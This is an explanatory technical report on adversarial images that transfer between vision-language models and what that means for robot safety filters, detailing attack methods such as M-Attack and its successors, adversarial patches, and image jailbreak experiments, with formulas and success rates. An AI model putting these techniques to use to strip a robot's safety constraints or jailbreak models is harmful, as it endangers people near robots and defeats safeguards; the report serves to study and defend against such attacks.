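# Adversarial images that transfer between vision-language models, and what extra models or lidar add to robot safety constraints

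## How a robot gets safety rules from camera images, and how an attack can carry over between models

Robots that work among people need safety constraints, which are rules that limit how they may move. Engineers can write some of these rules in advance, such as keeping the arm clear of the table. Others depend on what the objects are. For example, an arm may carry a dry sponge over a laptop, but not a full cup of water. For rooms that nobody has prepared, several research groups derive such rules from the output of a vision-language model, which takes images and text and either answers in text or scores how well an image and a text match.

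The robot's safety then depends on how a model interprets an image. An adversarial image is one that somebody has deliberately changed to make a model misinterpret it. An image made to mislead one model often misleads others too. A robot could consult several models, or check them against lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses. The added protection depends on how often a single altered scene misleads every source at once.

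A home robot carrying a full cup of water to a desk, past an open laptop, needs a rule that keeps the cup out of the space above the laptop.

### From the picture to the rule

*Semantically Safe Robot Manipulation* (Brunke, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes an early system that produces this rule. A depth camera takes 50 to 200 pictures of the scene, and a segmentation program cuts out the objects in them. CLIP, a family of paired image and text encoders, turns each cut-out into a vector. The system compares that vector with the vectors of the category names in a standard list of indoor objects, and the closest name becomes the object's label. The language model GPT-4o then receives the labels, a short description of the scene and the name of the object in the gripper. For a cup of water and a laptop, its output is that "above" the laptop is an unsafe position for the cup, that the arm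 should move cautiously near the laptop, and that the cup must stay upright.

The system asks GPT-4o each question about position several times and takes the majority answer. This reduces inconsistency in GPT-4o's answers, but it cannot correct a wrong label because every repetition uses the same label.

To turn "above the laptop" into geometry, the program copies the laptop's measured points upward until they leave the robot's reach, then fits a smooth surface around the whole column. A function h(x) of the robot's state x is negative inside the column, zero on its surface and positive outside. A safety filter, software that changes the planned motion as little as possible so that it obeys the constraints, then applies the control barrier condition:

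**h(x) ≥ 0 is safe, and the filter enforces dh/dt ≥ −αh(x).**

Here α is a positive number that sets how fast the robot may reduce its margin. With h in metres and α at 0.25 per second, the robot may approach at 25 centimetres per second from a metre away, but only at 2.5 centimetres per second from ten centimetres away. Integrating the inequality gives h(t) ≥ h(0)e^(−αt), so a robot that starts outside the column stays outside. In Brunke and colleagues' system, the filter solves a small optimisation problem 45 times a second to find joint velocities that satisfy the condition for every constraint while staying as close as possible to the commanded ones.

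The guarantee covers only that list. If the system never created an h for the laptop, a path straight over the keyboard already satisfies every inequality the filter checks. The closest permitted motion is then the commanded motion, so the filter passes it on unchanged. Tsai, Lyu and colleagues (2026) likewise argue in *Building Trustworthy Household Robots through Open-World Safety* that a reliable filter gives no protection against a relationship that its rule leaves out.

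In trials by Brunke and colleagues, people steered the arm by remote control with a cup of water in its gripper, in a scene with a laptop and books. Without a filter, the arm violated at least one constraint in 59.4% of time steps. A filter with only the geometric rules reduced this to 41.9%, and the semantic filter reduced it to zero. The trials counted violations of the constraints that the system itself had generated, so the zero is evidence about enforcement. The 41.9% is more relevant to an attack, because the geometric filter had no rule about the space above the laptop, and an attacker would want the full system to lack that rule too.

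An attacker can try to cause either a missing constraint or a false one. A constraint is missing when the robot doesn't get a safety rule it needs. For example, if the system labels the laptop "book", GPT-4o may return no rule against moving water above it, or a less strict one, and the robot carries the cup over the keyboard. A false constraint is an unnecessary rule. If the system labels a placemat "laptop", the robot takes a detour around a harmless object, and with enough false constraints it cannot move at all. False constraints are usually the milder error, but a robot that stops while holding a full cup still has to put the cup down somewhere, as Tsai and colleagues point out about abandoned tasks.

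False and missing constraints both occur without an attacker. On a reference set of more than 50 constraints, Brunke and colleagues measured 60% precision and 99% recall, so about two in five proposed constraints were false and about one in a hundred needed constraints was missing. They had adjusted the prompt on this set. The test covered GPT-4o's reasoning about named objects, so errors in reading the image would add to these.

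### What later systems leave to the model

AEGIS, presented in *VLSA* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, December 2025), gives the vision-language model a more direct role. It guards a vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and an instruction directly into robot movements. The vision-language model (GLM-4.5V) receives the camera image and the task, and must name the single most critical obstacle, for instance "red milk carton". An object detector searches the image for that obstacle, and AEGIS keeps only the detection with the highest confidence. It uses depth data from two viewpoints to convert the detection into a point cloud, removes outliers, and encloses the remaining points in an ellipsoid. It then applies a barrier condition between that ellipsoid and another one around the gripper.

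In 1,600 simulated episodes, the arm avoided every collision in 77.9% of runs when it could only shift position, and in 68.9% when it could also rotate. Without the safety filter, the rates were 18.7% and 17.1%. Hu and colleagues also prove that the gripper will not hit the obstacle, provided that the safety assessment is accurate and the ellipsoid encloses the object. They attribute the remaining collisions mainly to perception errors: a wrongly named obstacle, a wrong location, or filtering that removed part of the object. Others involved parts of the arm that the safety filter does not cover.

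Because the model names only one obstacle, an altered image that makes it name the wrong object gives the robot a false constraint and leaves it without the one it needs. In *Your Model Already Knows*, Park, Zhang and colleagues (2026) observe that filters of this type are usually too slow to query the vision-language model more than once, at the start of a task. They simulated such a filter with perfect knowledge of the initial scene and then moved the obstacles. It collided in roughly 71% of episodes on average, compared with 27% for a filter that updated at every step. An attacker can also exploit the single query, because one misleading image at that moment can set the rules for the whole task.

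*Contextual Safety Reasoning and Grounding for Open-World Robots* (Ravichandran, Snyder and colleagues, 2026) describes CORE, a navigation system for mobile robots. CORE continuously queries the model Gemma 3, which infers rules such as "keep away from the area around the wet-floor sign" from the robot's own camera images. Of 60 simulated runs, two (3.3%) failed because the model missed the context at a key moment and produced the correct rule too late to help. One (1.7%) failed because the system put the rule in the wrong place, and none failed because the filter didn't enforce a rule.

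CORE also has a probabilistic guarantee that 90% of trajectories should be safe, provided that the system identifies unsafe regions before the robot enters them. Ravichandran and colleagues calibrated the detection rate used in this guarantee on 100 ordinary images, and reserved a third of the permitted risk for the contexts the model handles worst. An attacker can create one of those contexts on every run. The calibration then no longer represents the robot's conditions, so the 90% guarantee no longer holds.

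Designers can also give the model less to decide. *Semantically Adaptive Control Barrier Functions with Vision-Language Models for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (Chen and Chandra, 2026) describes a navigation system in which geometry creates the barrier around each obstacle and the model only sets α, within a cap that depends on distance and speed. The robot left 0.405 metres more room for a person than for a harmless object in the same place. If the model were misled, the person could lose that extra room, but the collision barrier would remain. However, this design cannot forbid the robot from moving through the air above a laptop, because there is nothing there to collide with.

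Feng, Zhang and Bansal (2025), in *From Words to Safety*, take the rule from the user's words and use images only to find the objects the rule mentions. An altered image can't delete a rule such as "do not go beneath tables", but it can hide the table, and the rule then has no location to restrict. At the other extreme, Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2026), in *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters*, consider asking a vision-language model whether a scene violates a rule and using the answer as the sign of h, so a wrong answer would move the safety boundary.

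### Why different models have parts in common

Most vision-language models have three parts. According to *Encoder-Free Multimodal LLMs Learn Implicit Encoders* (2026), the dominant design attaches a ready-made image encoder to a ready-made language model. The encoder turns the picture into numbers, and a small connector converts these into a form the language model accepts. *Combating Textual Noise and Redundancy* (2026) describes LLaVA-1.5, a widely used open model, as combining an image encoder from CLIP, a two-layer connector network and the language model Vicuna.

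Radford and colleagues introduced CLIP in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), after training it on 400 million pairs of images and texts. Its training task, which *Fine-Grained Classification* (2025) sets out, is to work out which caption belongs to which picture. A batch of N pairs allows N × N combinations, of which N are correct. Let s(i,j) be the cosine similarity between the vector of image i and the vector of text j, that is, the cosine of the angle between them. Training minimises

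L = −(1/2N) Σᵢ [ log( e^(s(i,i)/τ) / Σⱼ e^(s(i,j)/τ) ) + log( e^(s(i,i)/τ) / Σⱼ e^(s(j,i)/τ) ) ],

where τ is a scaling number. The first logarithm rewards picking the right caption for each image and the other rewards picking the right image for each caption. The result is a space in which a photograph of a laptop lies near the word "laptop". Brunke and colleagues' labelling step reads its answer off this space directly. CLIP also learned to read text in images, which is what makes it open to typographic attacks, the misuse of readable words placed in a scene.

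Training an encoder at this scale is expensive, and trained encoders work well for many purposes, so developers reuse them. *Seeing What Tastes Good* (2025) lists LLaVA-1.5 as using CLIP, and PaliGemma, an open model from Google, as using SigLIP, a later encoder trained on about four billion pairs. *MultiInpaintCOCO* (2026) reports that the Gemma and Qwen families use image encoders from SigLIP 2. The models in CORE and in Chen and Chandra's robot also come from these two families. A household that ran both systems would get constraints from two differently named sources whose encoders might be closely related.

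Models that reuse an image encoder often leave it unchanged. In *A Strong Baseline for Evaluating Vision Encoders in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Yang, Tang and colleagues (2026) built 210 models from 70 image encoders and three small language models, using a common recipe that never changes the encoder's parameters. They stress that the encoder determines what visual information reaches the language model. If two models use the same unchanged encoder and prepare images in the same way, a picture of a laptop that makes the encoder output "book-like" numbers will leave both models working from the same misleading numbers.

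Models with separate encoders can still share training data. As *Parrot Captions Teach CLIP to Spot Text* (2023) explains, the two billion pairs in the public LAION-2B collection were filtered using OpenAI's CLIP, so the OpenCLIP models trained on them inherit some of CLIP's biases. Training objectives also overlap. SigLIP scores each image-text pair separately instead of ranking all the captions in a batch, but it too pulls matching images and texts together. These similarities make shared failures plausible, meaning that several sources make errors on the same input more often than they would if their errors were independent. How often this happens has to be measured by experiment.

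### Adversarial images and transfer

Making an adversarial image is an optimisation problem with a limit. Let x be the original picture, δ the change, and J a score that grows as the model's output approaches what the attacker wants. The attacker looks for

max J(x + δ), subject to |δₚ| ≤ ε for every pixel value p.

The limit ε is the perturbation budget, for example 16 of 255 brightness steps. Against the CLIP labelling step, J could be the image's similarity to "book" minus its similarity to "laptop". The attacker calculates how J responds to each pixel, moves all pixels a little in the direction that increases J, cuts back any change that exceeds ε, and repeats. Once the image is more similar to "book" than to any other name on the list, the label changes to "book" and the laptop rule may never be created.

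This kind of budget suits an attacker who can alter the image file or the camera feed. Someone who can only change the room would use an adversarial patch, a conspicuous printed pattern that covers a small area. Pang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Black-Box Adversarial Patch Attacks on VLAs via Ancestor VLM Exploitation*, allow the patch any colours but limit it to 5% of the image, which is a 50-by-50-pixel square in a 224-by-224 image. They optimise its average effect over random positions, rotations and lighting, because the attacker does not know where the camera will view it from.

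Calculating how J changes with each pixel requires the model's parameters. An attacker with full access has the parameters of the target model, which is the model the attack is meant to mislead. Partial access might mean knowing which image encoder the target contains, or being able to send it pictures and read the answers. An attacker with no access has neither the parameters nor the answers. Access to the model is separate from what the attacker can observe of the robot. *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics* (2026) assumes an attacker who sees only the beginning of a task but uses the model's internal attention maps to decide where to put the patch.

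An attacker without access to the target model can make the image on a different model, called a surrogate, and hope that it also works on the target. If it does, the attack has transferred. Pang and colleagues tested transfer to OpenVLA, a vision-language-action model that its developers derived from the public model Prismatic-7B. They made patches on three public models without using OpenVLA.

| Patch in the camera image | What the surrogate shares with OpenVLA | Tasks OpenVLA completed |
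|---|---|---|
| None | – | 68.8% |
| Random noise | – | 49.0% |
| Made on PaliGemma | At most part of the image encoder's design | 48.7% |
| Made on LLaVA-1.5 | Language model, not the image encoder | 43.8% |
| Made on Prismatic-7B | Both; it is the direct ancestor | 33.2% |

Random noise alone causes more than half of the damage, so the fair measure of the attack is the further drop from 49.0% to 33.2%. Most of that drop disappears when the surrogate has a different image encoder, even with the same language model. Related encoders don't guarantee transfer either. In the PaliGemma row, the patch did no better than noise, even though PaliGemma's encoder derives from SigLIP and OpenVLA's combines SigLIP with another encoder.

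An attack made on one model also may not transfer to a model derived from it. The robot policy π0.5 derives from PaliGemma, but it completed about 93% of its tasks when attacked with patches made on PaliGemma, compared with 94.6% with random noise. Pang and colleagues attribute this to heavy retraining and to the way π0.5 refines its movements over many steps. They tested in simulation and on still images, and measured task failures, which are a less specific goal for an attacker than removing one particular safety constraint.

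### Misleading one source, misleading all of them, and the cost

The attack success rate is the share of attempts that mislead one target model as intended. For a robot that consults several sources, the relevant figure is the joint success rate, which is the share of attempts in which the same attack misleads all of them. It can't be calculated from the individual rates alone. Suppose an attack misleads model A in 40 of 100 scenes and model B also in 40. If the errors were independent, both models would fail together in about 16 scenes. The actual number could range from zero, if they never fail in the same scene, to 40, if they always do. In general, for individual rates p and q, the joint rate lies between max(0, p + q − 1) and min(p, q).

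These bounds can be wide. With the patches made on Prismatic-7B, OpenVLA failed 66.8% of its tasks, and UniVLA, another descendant of the same model, failed 54.1%. If the two had faced the same patched episodes, both could have failed together in as few as 21% of them or as many as 54%. Pang and colleagues report the rates separately for each model, so their results can't narrow this range. Most transfer experiments are reported the same way, and an attack with a high success rate against each of five models may have only a modest rate against all five at once. Whether the attacker needs to fool all five depends on the combination rule, which is how the robot turns several sources into one decision.

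An added source may also protect the robot by making the attack harder to carry out. The difficulty depends on the knowledge, computing, queries, materials and physical access the attack requires, and on the risk of discovery. In Pang and colleagues' attack, the attacker most needs to know which public model the robot's developers started from, and they note that concealing it would help the defender. The attack took 14,000 updates of the patch, each averaged over eight random distortions, which a small group could run on rented hardware. It needs no queries to the robot's model, so an operator watching for suspicious queries would find none. To attack a real robot, somebody would have to print the patch, enter the home and place the sheet where the camera sees it. The owner may notice a garish square beside the laptop and throw it away.

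## Altered photographs made with open models that commercial models misread

Since 2025, several groups have used open models to alter photographs so that commercial models describe something else entirely. In many cases this worked in most trials, and the groups made the images without querying the target model. Earlier attempts often failed. Pang and colleagues' patches also lost most of their effect when the surrogate had a different image encoder from the target. That result alone would suggest that a robot that gets its safety constraints from a commercial model is hard to attack, because the companies do not disclose which encoders their models contain.

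### How M-Attack works

*A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) introduced M-Attack, the method that most later ones build on. The attacker starts with a photograph to alter, such as one of a laptop, and a target photograph of what the model should identify instead, such as a book. An earlier attack, AttackVLM, changed the first photograph until a surrogate encoder gave it nearly the same vector as the second. AttackVLM succeeded in at most 2% of attempts on three commercial models.

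Li, Zhao and colleagues examined why such attacks failed and found that the changes were spread almost evenly over the picture and held no clear detail of the target. In about a fifth of the failures, the commercial model used vague words such as "blurry" or "abstract" in its description, so the changes had affected the model without giving it anything definite to describe.

M-Attack compares parts of the pictures instead. At each of 300 steps, the program cuts a random rectangle out of the altered picture, covering between half and all of it, and enlarges the rectangle to full size. It does the same with the target photograph. Then it adjusts the pixels to increase

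(1/m) Σⱼ cos( fⱼ(crop of x + δ), fⱼ(crop of t) ), subject to |δₚ| ≤ ε for every pixel value p.

Here t is the target photograph and fⱼ(·) is the vector from the jth of m surrogates. As before, x is the original picture and δ is the change. Each step changes a pixel value in the crop by about one brightness level, and the perturbation budget ε is 16 out of 255.

Comparing whole pictures, without cropping, gave the highest similarity on the surrogates, which the attack tries to maximise, but the lowest success on commercial models. A likely reason is that, with a fixed frame, the program can find a pattern that works on one encoder at one exact alignment and has no effect on any other. Random crops shift and rescale everything at every step, so a pattern keeps its effect only if it resembles the target under many framings. Because the crops overlap most in the middle of the picture, recognisable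 shapes from the target build up there.

Li, Zhao and colleagues ran ablation tests, removing or replacing one component at a time, and the results fit this account. Random shifts and rotations worked fairly well in place of crops, but random colour changes did not. Cropping the altered picture was essential, while cropping the target photograph made little difference.

M-Attack also averages over three surrogate encoders, all CLIP-type, which divide a picture into square patches 14, 16 or 32 pixels wide. Encoders with small patches contribute fine detail to the attack, and those with large patches contribute overall shape. Success fell by about 40% when Li, Zhao and colleagues used a single surrogate.

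### M-Attack's results, and what counts as success

The tests used 100 photographs, each 224 by 224 pixels, from a 2017 competition on adversarial images. The commercial model described both the altered photograph and the target photograph, and a language model rated the similarity of the two descriptions from 0 to 1. Any score above 0.3 counted as a success, which is a loose standard because the rating instructions assign 0.3 to 0.5 to descriptions that share a general theme but differ in content. As a stricter check, people wrote keywords for each target photograph, and GPT-4o checked whether the description of the altered photograph contained those keywords or words of similar meaning.

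| Target model | Similarity above 0.3 | At least one keyword | All keywords |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (OpenAI) | 95% | 82% | 13% |
| GPT-4.5 (OpenAI) | 95% | 82% | 15% |
| o1 (OpenAI, reasoning model) | 94% | 83% | 20% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash (Google) | 78% | 75% | 11% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (Anthropic) | 29% | 31% | 3% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (Anthropic) | 37% | 30% | 3% |

The attack usually makes a model describe the subject of the target photograph, but seldom the whole scene. On a larger set of 1,000 pictures, raising the similarity threshold from 0.3 to 0.5 reduced the success rate from 87% to 61% on GPT-4o, from 76% to 44% on Gemini and from 19% to 6% on Claude 3.5. The perturbation budget matters as much. Cutting it from 16 brightness steps to 8 reduced the success rate to 82% on GPT-4o, 46% on Gemini and 5% on Claude 3.5, and cutting it to 4 steps reduced the rates to 26%, 11% and 1%.

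Reasoning before answering did not protect o1. Li, Zhao and colleagues suggest this is because the reasoning takes place in text, after the image encoder has already produced misleading numbers. OpenAI's later model o3 can also enlarge parts of a picture while it reasons. A follow-up study, *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026), describes cases in which o3 flagged the centre of the picture as uncertain and zoomed in, yet still gave a final answer close to the target. The study's improved attack succeeded on o3 in 98% of attempts.

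### M-Attack-V2

The follow-up study began with a flaw in M-Attack. At each step, the program calculates a gradient, which shows how the similarity score changes with each pixel. The gradients from two successive crops were nearly unrelated, with a cosine similarity close to zero, even though the crops shared many pixels and should have produced similar gradients. Many of the program's changes to the pixels therefore reversed earlier ones.

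Zhao and colleagues identify two causes. The first is that most current image encoders divide the picture into patches along a fixed grid, so a shift of a few pixels changes the contents of every patch and therefore the gradient. The second is cropping the target photograph, which changes the goal at every step.

M-Attack-V2 averages the gradients of K crops, normally ten, before it changes any pixels. If a single crop's gradient has variance σ² and the deviations of different crops have an average correlation ρ, the variance of the average is at most

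σ²/K + ((K − 1)/K) ρσ².

Averaging the gradients from ten crops reduces the variance to a tenth if their deviations are uncorrelated. It preserves the part of the gradient that all crops share, which is the part most likely to carry over to an unknown encoder. M-Attack-V2 also crops the target photograph only slightly, adds two similar photographs from a public collection as secondary targets, and uses a running average to carry gradients over from earlier steps. Together these changes raised the agreement between successive steps from almost zero to about 0.2. The method also uses four CLIP-type surrogates, two of them with 32-pixel patches.

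The first tests used 100 photographs and the same 0.3 threshold. Success rates were 100% on GPT-5, 97% on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 30% on Claude 4 with extended thinking, compared with 98%, 83% and 8% for the original M-Attack.

### Why the rates on Claude were low, and why they rose

Claude's much lower rate in those tests was therefore real, and the surrogates' patch size explains at least part of it. When Li, Zhao and colleagues removed the surrogate with 32-pixel patches from M-Attack, success on Claude 3.5 fell from 26% to 3%, but it hardly changed on GPT-4o (95% to 91%) or Gemini 2.0 (78% to 81%). Removing the surrogate with 14-pixel patches instead reduced success most on the other two models, to 66% on GPT-4o and 39% on Gemini 2.0.

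Zhao and colleagues tested the effect more directly, with pairs of surrogates that had the same patch size:

| Pair of surrogates | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude 3.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP-type, 14-pixel patches | 94% | 92% | 6% |
| CLIP-type, 16-pixel patches | 96% | 91% | 16% |
| CLIP-type, 32-pixel patches | 79% | 59% | 70% |
| DINOv2, 14-pixel patches | 91% | 81% | 5% |

With the third pair, Claude 3.7 is a little easier to mislead than Gemini, though an attacker who tried only the first pair would conclude that it is robust. Claude's encoder may have used coarse patches, or the software may have shrunk pictures in a way that removed fine detail, but outsiders can't check either. Patch size can't be the whole explanation, because the four surrogates of M-Attack-V2 reached 67% on Claude 3.7 and only 30% on Claude 4.

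The attacks in the DINOv2 row were made on two image encoders that learned from pictures alone, without captions. They still misled GPT-4o in 91% of attempts, so a different training objective doesn't make an encoder's errors independent of those of other models.

Claude's advantage did not last. In a later version of their paper, Zhao and colleagues report attack success rates of 97% on Claude Sonnet 5.5, 98% on xAI's Grok 4.7 and 95% on Gemini 3.8 Flash, compared with 60% on GPT-6 Astra and 61% on GPT-6.1 Sol. Better attacks only partly explain the change, since the unchanged M-Attack from 2025 reached 85% on Claude Sonnet 5.5 and 40% on GPT-6 Astra.

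Two other groups tested the same M-Attack with a stricter threshold of 0.5, and their results show that GPT became harder to mislead than Claude in newer versions. *Multi-Paradigm Collaborative Adversarial Attack Against Multi-Modal Large Language Models* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the attack misled GPT-5 in 68% of attempts and Claude 3.5 in 4%. *Adversarial Attacks Against MLLMs via Progressive Resolution Processing and Adaptive Feature Alignment* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) reports rates of 23% for GPT-5.4 and 44% for Claude 4.6. Both companies had probably changed how their models process images. For a robot's designer, this means a provider's update can remove resistance measured on an earlier model.

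### Surrogates trained in other ways

Li, Xu and colleagues reasoned that an attack made only on CLIP-type encoders would exploit quirks that come from their shared training task. Their method, MPCAttack, keeps M-Attack's three CLIP-type surrogates and adds DINOv2 and InternVL3-1B, a small open vision-language model whose image encoder was trained together with its language model.

For each picture, MPCAttack scales the vectors from the three kinds of model to length one and joins them end to end. It then changes the altered picture so that its joint vector becomes more similar to the target's and less similar to the original's. The cosine similarity of two joint vectors is the average of the three separate similarities, much like the average in M-Attack, though Li, Xu and colleagues credit the joint vector with balancing the three kinds of model. The push away from the original picture and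 the use of text are more substantial novelties. InternVL3 describes the original and target pictures, and CLIP's text encoder turns each description into a vector that becomes part of the goal.

With the 0.5 threshold and 1,000 pictures, MPCAttack succeeded on GPT-5 in 88% of attempts, on GPT-4o in 78%, on Gemini 2.0 in 79% and on Claude 3.5 in 8%. To measure the effect of the surrogates alone, Li, Xu and colleagues added the extra models to M-Attack and left out the rest of MPCAttack:

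| Target model | M-Attack | M-Attack with the added surrogates | MPCAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 17.3% | 24.2% | 32.5% |
| InternVL3-8B | 68.1% | 79.7% | 88.7% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 59.9% | 69.6% | 73.9% |
| GLM-4.1V-9B | 31.0% | 33.0% | 58.2% |

The gain from diversity alone is 2 to 12 points. It is largest on InternVL3-8B, a larger model from the same family as one of the added surrogates, so some of that gain may come from similarity between the two models. CLIP was still the most useful component, since removing it lowered attack success the most. Replacing it with SigLIP 2 also lowered success.

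Zhao and colleagues ran a similar test on commercial models by adding the same two models to the surrogates of M-Attack-V2. The attack's success rate rose from 60% to 73% on GPT-6 Astra, from 61% to 75% on GPT-6.1 Sol and from 76% to 83% on the related GPT-6 Luna. These gains are uncertain because other runs of M-Attack-V2 in the same paper, apparently with the same settings and the original surrogates, gave 68% and 69% on Astra, and 58% and 72% on Luna. With 100 pictures and some randomness in the models' answers, differences of around ten points can arise by chance.

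The same study measured how well attacks made on one open encoder carry over to the vectors of another. Attacks made on a smaller DINOv2 model affected DINOv2-Base the most, with a score of 0.45, compared with 0.11 to 0.24 for attacks made on CLIP-type encoders. For a CLIP-type encoder with 32-pixel patches, trained on the public LAION collection, the most effective attacks were those made on OpenAI's CLIP with the same patch size (0.49). Attacks made on the other encoders scored between 0.21 and 0.34, even when those encoders had also been trained on LAION. Two encoders from different developers can thus share a weakness because they divide images into patches of the same size.

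PRAF-Attack, by Wang and colleagues, uses MPCAttack's five surrogates differently. It aims first at a coarse 56-by-56-pixel version of the target photograph, then at finer ones, to set the overall layout before the details. It matches vectors from each encoder's intermediate layers as well as its final output. It selects the layers whose gradients agree best with the overall goal, and within them uses only the 60% of patches that already match the target most closely.

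Their comparison covers 1,000 pairs of pictures at the 0.5 threshold, and includes the Claude models most recently tested at that standard:

| Target model | M-Attack | M-Attack-V2 | MPCAttack | PRAF-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 68.1% | 83.9% | 87.9% | 92.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 23.0% | 36.9% | 38.3% | 60.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 | 27.9% | 43.8% | 62.5% | 70.2% |
| Claude 4.6 | 44.2% | 64.5% | 67.1% | 69.2% |
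| Claude 4.7 | 52.7% | 70.2% | 72.4% | 76.5% |

The intermediate layers account for much of the gain on GPT-5.4. In a smaller test on 100 pairs, leaving them out reduced success from 69% to 36% on GPT-5.4 and from 76% to 60% on Claude 4.6. A better use of the same five open models raised success by more than 20 points on GPT-5.4, which had looked fairly resistant to MPCAttack, so an attacker does not need new surrogates to improve.

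Success rates from different papers are hard to compare, even for the same attack and model, so comparisons within one paper are more reliable than any single percentage. Li, Xu and colleagues measured 17% for M-Attack on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, while Wang and colleagues measured 54% with the same threshold and number of pictures, possibly because they used different target photographs. The reference text also affects the rate. MPCAttack's average success on four commercial models was 63% in Li, Xu and colleagues' main test, but 19% when they compared the models' descriptions with captions that people had written for another set of photographs.

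### Hiding an object takes less than replacing it

All the rates so far are for targeted attacks, in which the model must describe the attacker's chosen picture. An attacker needs that control to create a false constraint, but to block a real one, it may be enough to stop the model from recognising the object.

Li, Xu and colleagues also measured this easier goal, counting an attempt as successful when the description no longer matched the original picture. By this measure, MPCAttack succeeded in 99% of attempts on both GPT-5 and GPT-4o, 98% on Gemini 2.0 and 67% on Claude 3.5, where its targeted rate was only 8%. CoA, a much weaker attack with a targeted rate of 0.1% on Claude 3.5, also changed that model's description in 36% of attempts. Claude 3.5's descriptions seem to have varied a good deal under any disturbance, so much of the 67% may have little to do with MPCAttack's design.

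A model that misdescribes an altered picture may still detect some of its original content. In another test, Li, Xu and colleagues asked commercial models yes-or-no questions about the original content of altered pictures, where the correct answer was always "yes". The models answered wrongly in 38% to 64% of cases, depending on the model. The rate for GPT-5 was 45%, compared with 99% for descriptions. The two tests used different pictures, and the models would have got some answers wrong without any attack. Still, the gap suggests that a robot should ask specific questions, such as whether there is an electronic device below the planned path, instead of relying on a general description of the scene.

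Neither test matches what someone attacking a robot would want. The target photographs replace the subject of the whole picture, but removing one safety constraint requires changing how the model sees one object on a crowded desk while keeping the rest believable. If a robot is working at a desk and the model describes a child eating cake, the mismatch is an obvious reason to stop. None of these experiments measured whether a model's list of safety constraints changed.

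### From image files to a robot's camera

The experiments sent altered image files straight to the models. The tests closest to using a real camera damaged the files after the attack. Zhao and colleagues found that ordinary JPEG compression did little to weaken M-Attack-V2, which still succeeded in 97% of attempts on GPT-4o, 68% on Claude 3.7 and 82% on Gemini 2.5. Adding random noise to the images lowered MPCAttack's average success rate on four open models from 63% to 51%.

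A stronger defence, DiffPure, adds noise to the picture and then has an image-generating model reconstruct it. At a light setting, M-Attack-V2 still succeeded 72% of the time on GPT-4o and 20% on Claude 3.7. A heavy setting reduced success to between 6% and 8% on all three commercial models. At that strength, however, the defence comes close to generating a new picture, so using it on a robot would require assurance that the laptop still appears in the result. The attacks also weren't designed to counter DiffPure, and an attacker who expected it could include it in the optimisation.

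The changes amount to at most 6% of the brightness range, so printing errors, glare or a different viewing angle, as well as compression, could distort them in a printed version. They also cover the whole frame, while a print would fill only part of the robot's view. The reported experiments did not photograph printed versions, so their success rates apply to an attacker who can alter the camera feed or the stored images.

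Such an attacker needs little equipment. M-Attack-V2, reduced to two crops per step, took 24 seconds per picture on one consumer graphics card. That is too slow to alter live video frame by frame, but it may be fast enough against a robot that queries its vision-language model only once per task. People checking the images would often miss the change. Volunteers asked by Zhao and colleagues to pick out altered pictures identified 42% of those made with the full budget and 27% of those made with half of it.

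Like the paper by Pang and colleagues, the four papers give a separate success rate for each model but no joint rate, which would show how often the same picture misled all of them. M-Attack's published rates can't be combined, because the 29% on Claude 3.5 came from pictures made with a smaller step size than those sent to GPT-4o and Gemini. The newer rates of 97% on Claude Sonnet 5.5, 95% on Gemini 3.8 Flash and 60% on GPT-6 Astra do limit what the joint rate could be. If all three models received the same 100 altered pictures, between 52 and 60 of the pictures misled all three.

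## Image attacks that fail to carry over between models

M-Attack and its successors mislead commercial models that the attacker has never queried. Other image attacks also adjust pixels step by step, but they succeed almost every time against one model and have almost no effect on others. Consulting a second model would protect a robot well against these attacks, so how they differ from M-Attack matters.

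Most of the evidence is about jailbreaks, which are inputs that make a model comply with harmful requests it would normally refuse. Someone who wants to remove a robot's safety constraint has a different goal, so these results only partly apply to robots.

### Jailbreak images that worked only on the models they were made for

In *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024) tested more than 40 open models. Most came from Prismatic, a public collection of models that combine different image encoders, language models and training data. The team built 18 more by pairing each of six language models with three encoder options: CLIP, SigLIP, and SigLIP together with DINOv2.

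The aim was a single image that would work with any harmful request. The program started from random noise or a photograph, 512 by 512 pixels, and adjusted the pixels over 50,000 steps to increase

Σₙ Σₘ log pₘ(rₙ | qₙ, image).

Here qₙ is a harmful request, rₙ is a helpful answer to it, and pₘ is the probability that the mth attacked model gives that answer. Schaeffer and colleagues state no limit on how much the attack could change the image, so the finished image did not have to resemble the original. Claude 3 Opus then rated how harmful and useful each model's answers were.

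Every image took fewer than 500 steps to jailbreak the model it was made on. Safety training of the language model did not slow the attack. The images had little or no effect on any other model, even one with the same image encoder or language model.

Attackers often try to improve transfer by optimizing an image against several surrogate models at once, as M-Attack does. Schaeffer and colleagues optimized images against three different groups of eight models. Each image jailbroke all eight models in its group but failed on every model outside it. Attacking eight models took about as many steps as attacking one.

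They suggest that the attacks fail to transfer because an image can vary in too many ways. A picture of that size can take roughly 10^2,000,000 forms, compared with at most about 10^100 for a short text attack known to transfer between language models. With so many pixels to adjust, the program can exploit a separate quirk in each of the eight models without having to find a weakness they share.

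### Partial transfer between close relatives

Schaeffer and colleagues then looked for cases in which transfer should be easy. They took nine versions of one model that shared a CLIP encoder, a language model and the random starting values for the connector between them. The versions differed in one detail of training. The first images came from a base version trained for one pass through its data.

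On three versions trained with additional data, these images raised the harmfulness score from about 15% to between 40% and 60%, compared with 87.5% on the base version. They also had some effect on later checkpoints, which are copies saved as the base version's training continued, but the effect faded with more training. After three passes, the score was about 40%, close to the 30% measured without an attack.

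The images had no effect on the ninth version, which differed from the base version in the order of training. Its developers trained the connector alone before training it together with the language model, whereas in the base version both were trained together from the start. The ninth version's connector therefore had different values from the base version's when the language model began to adapt to it.

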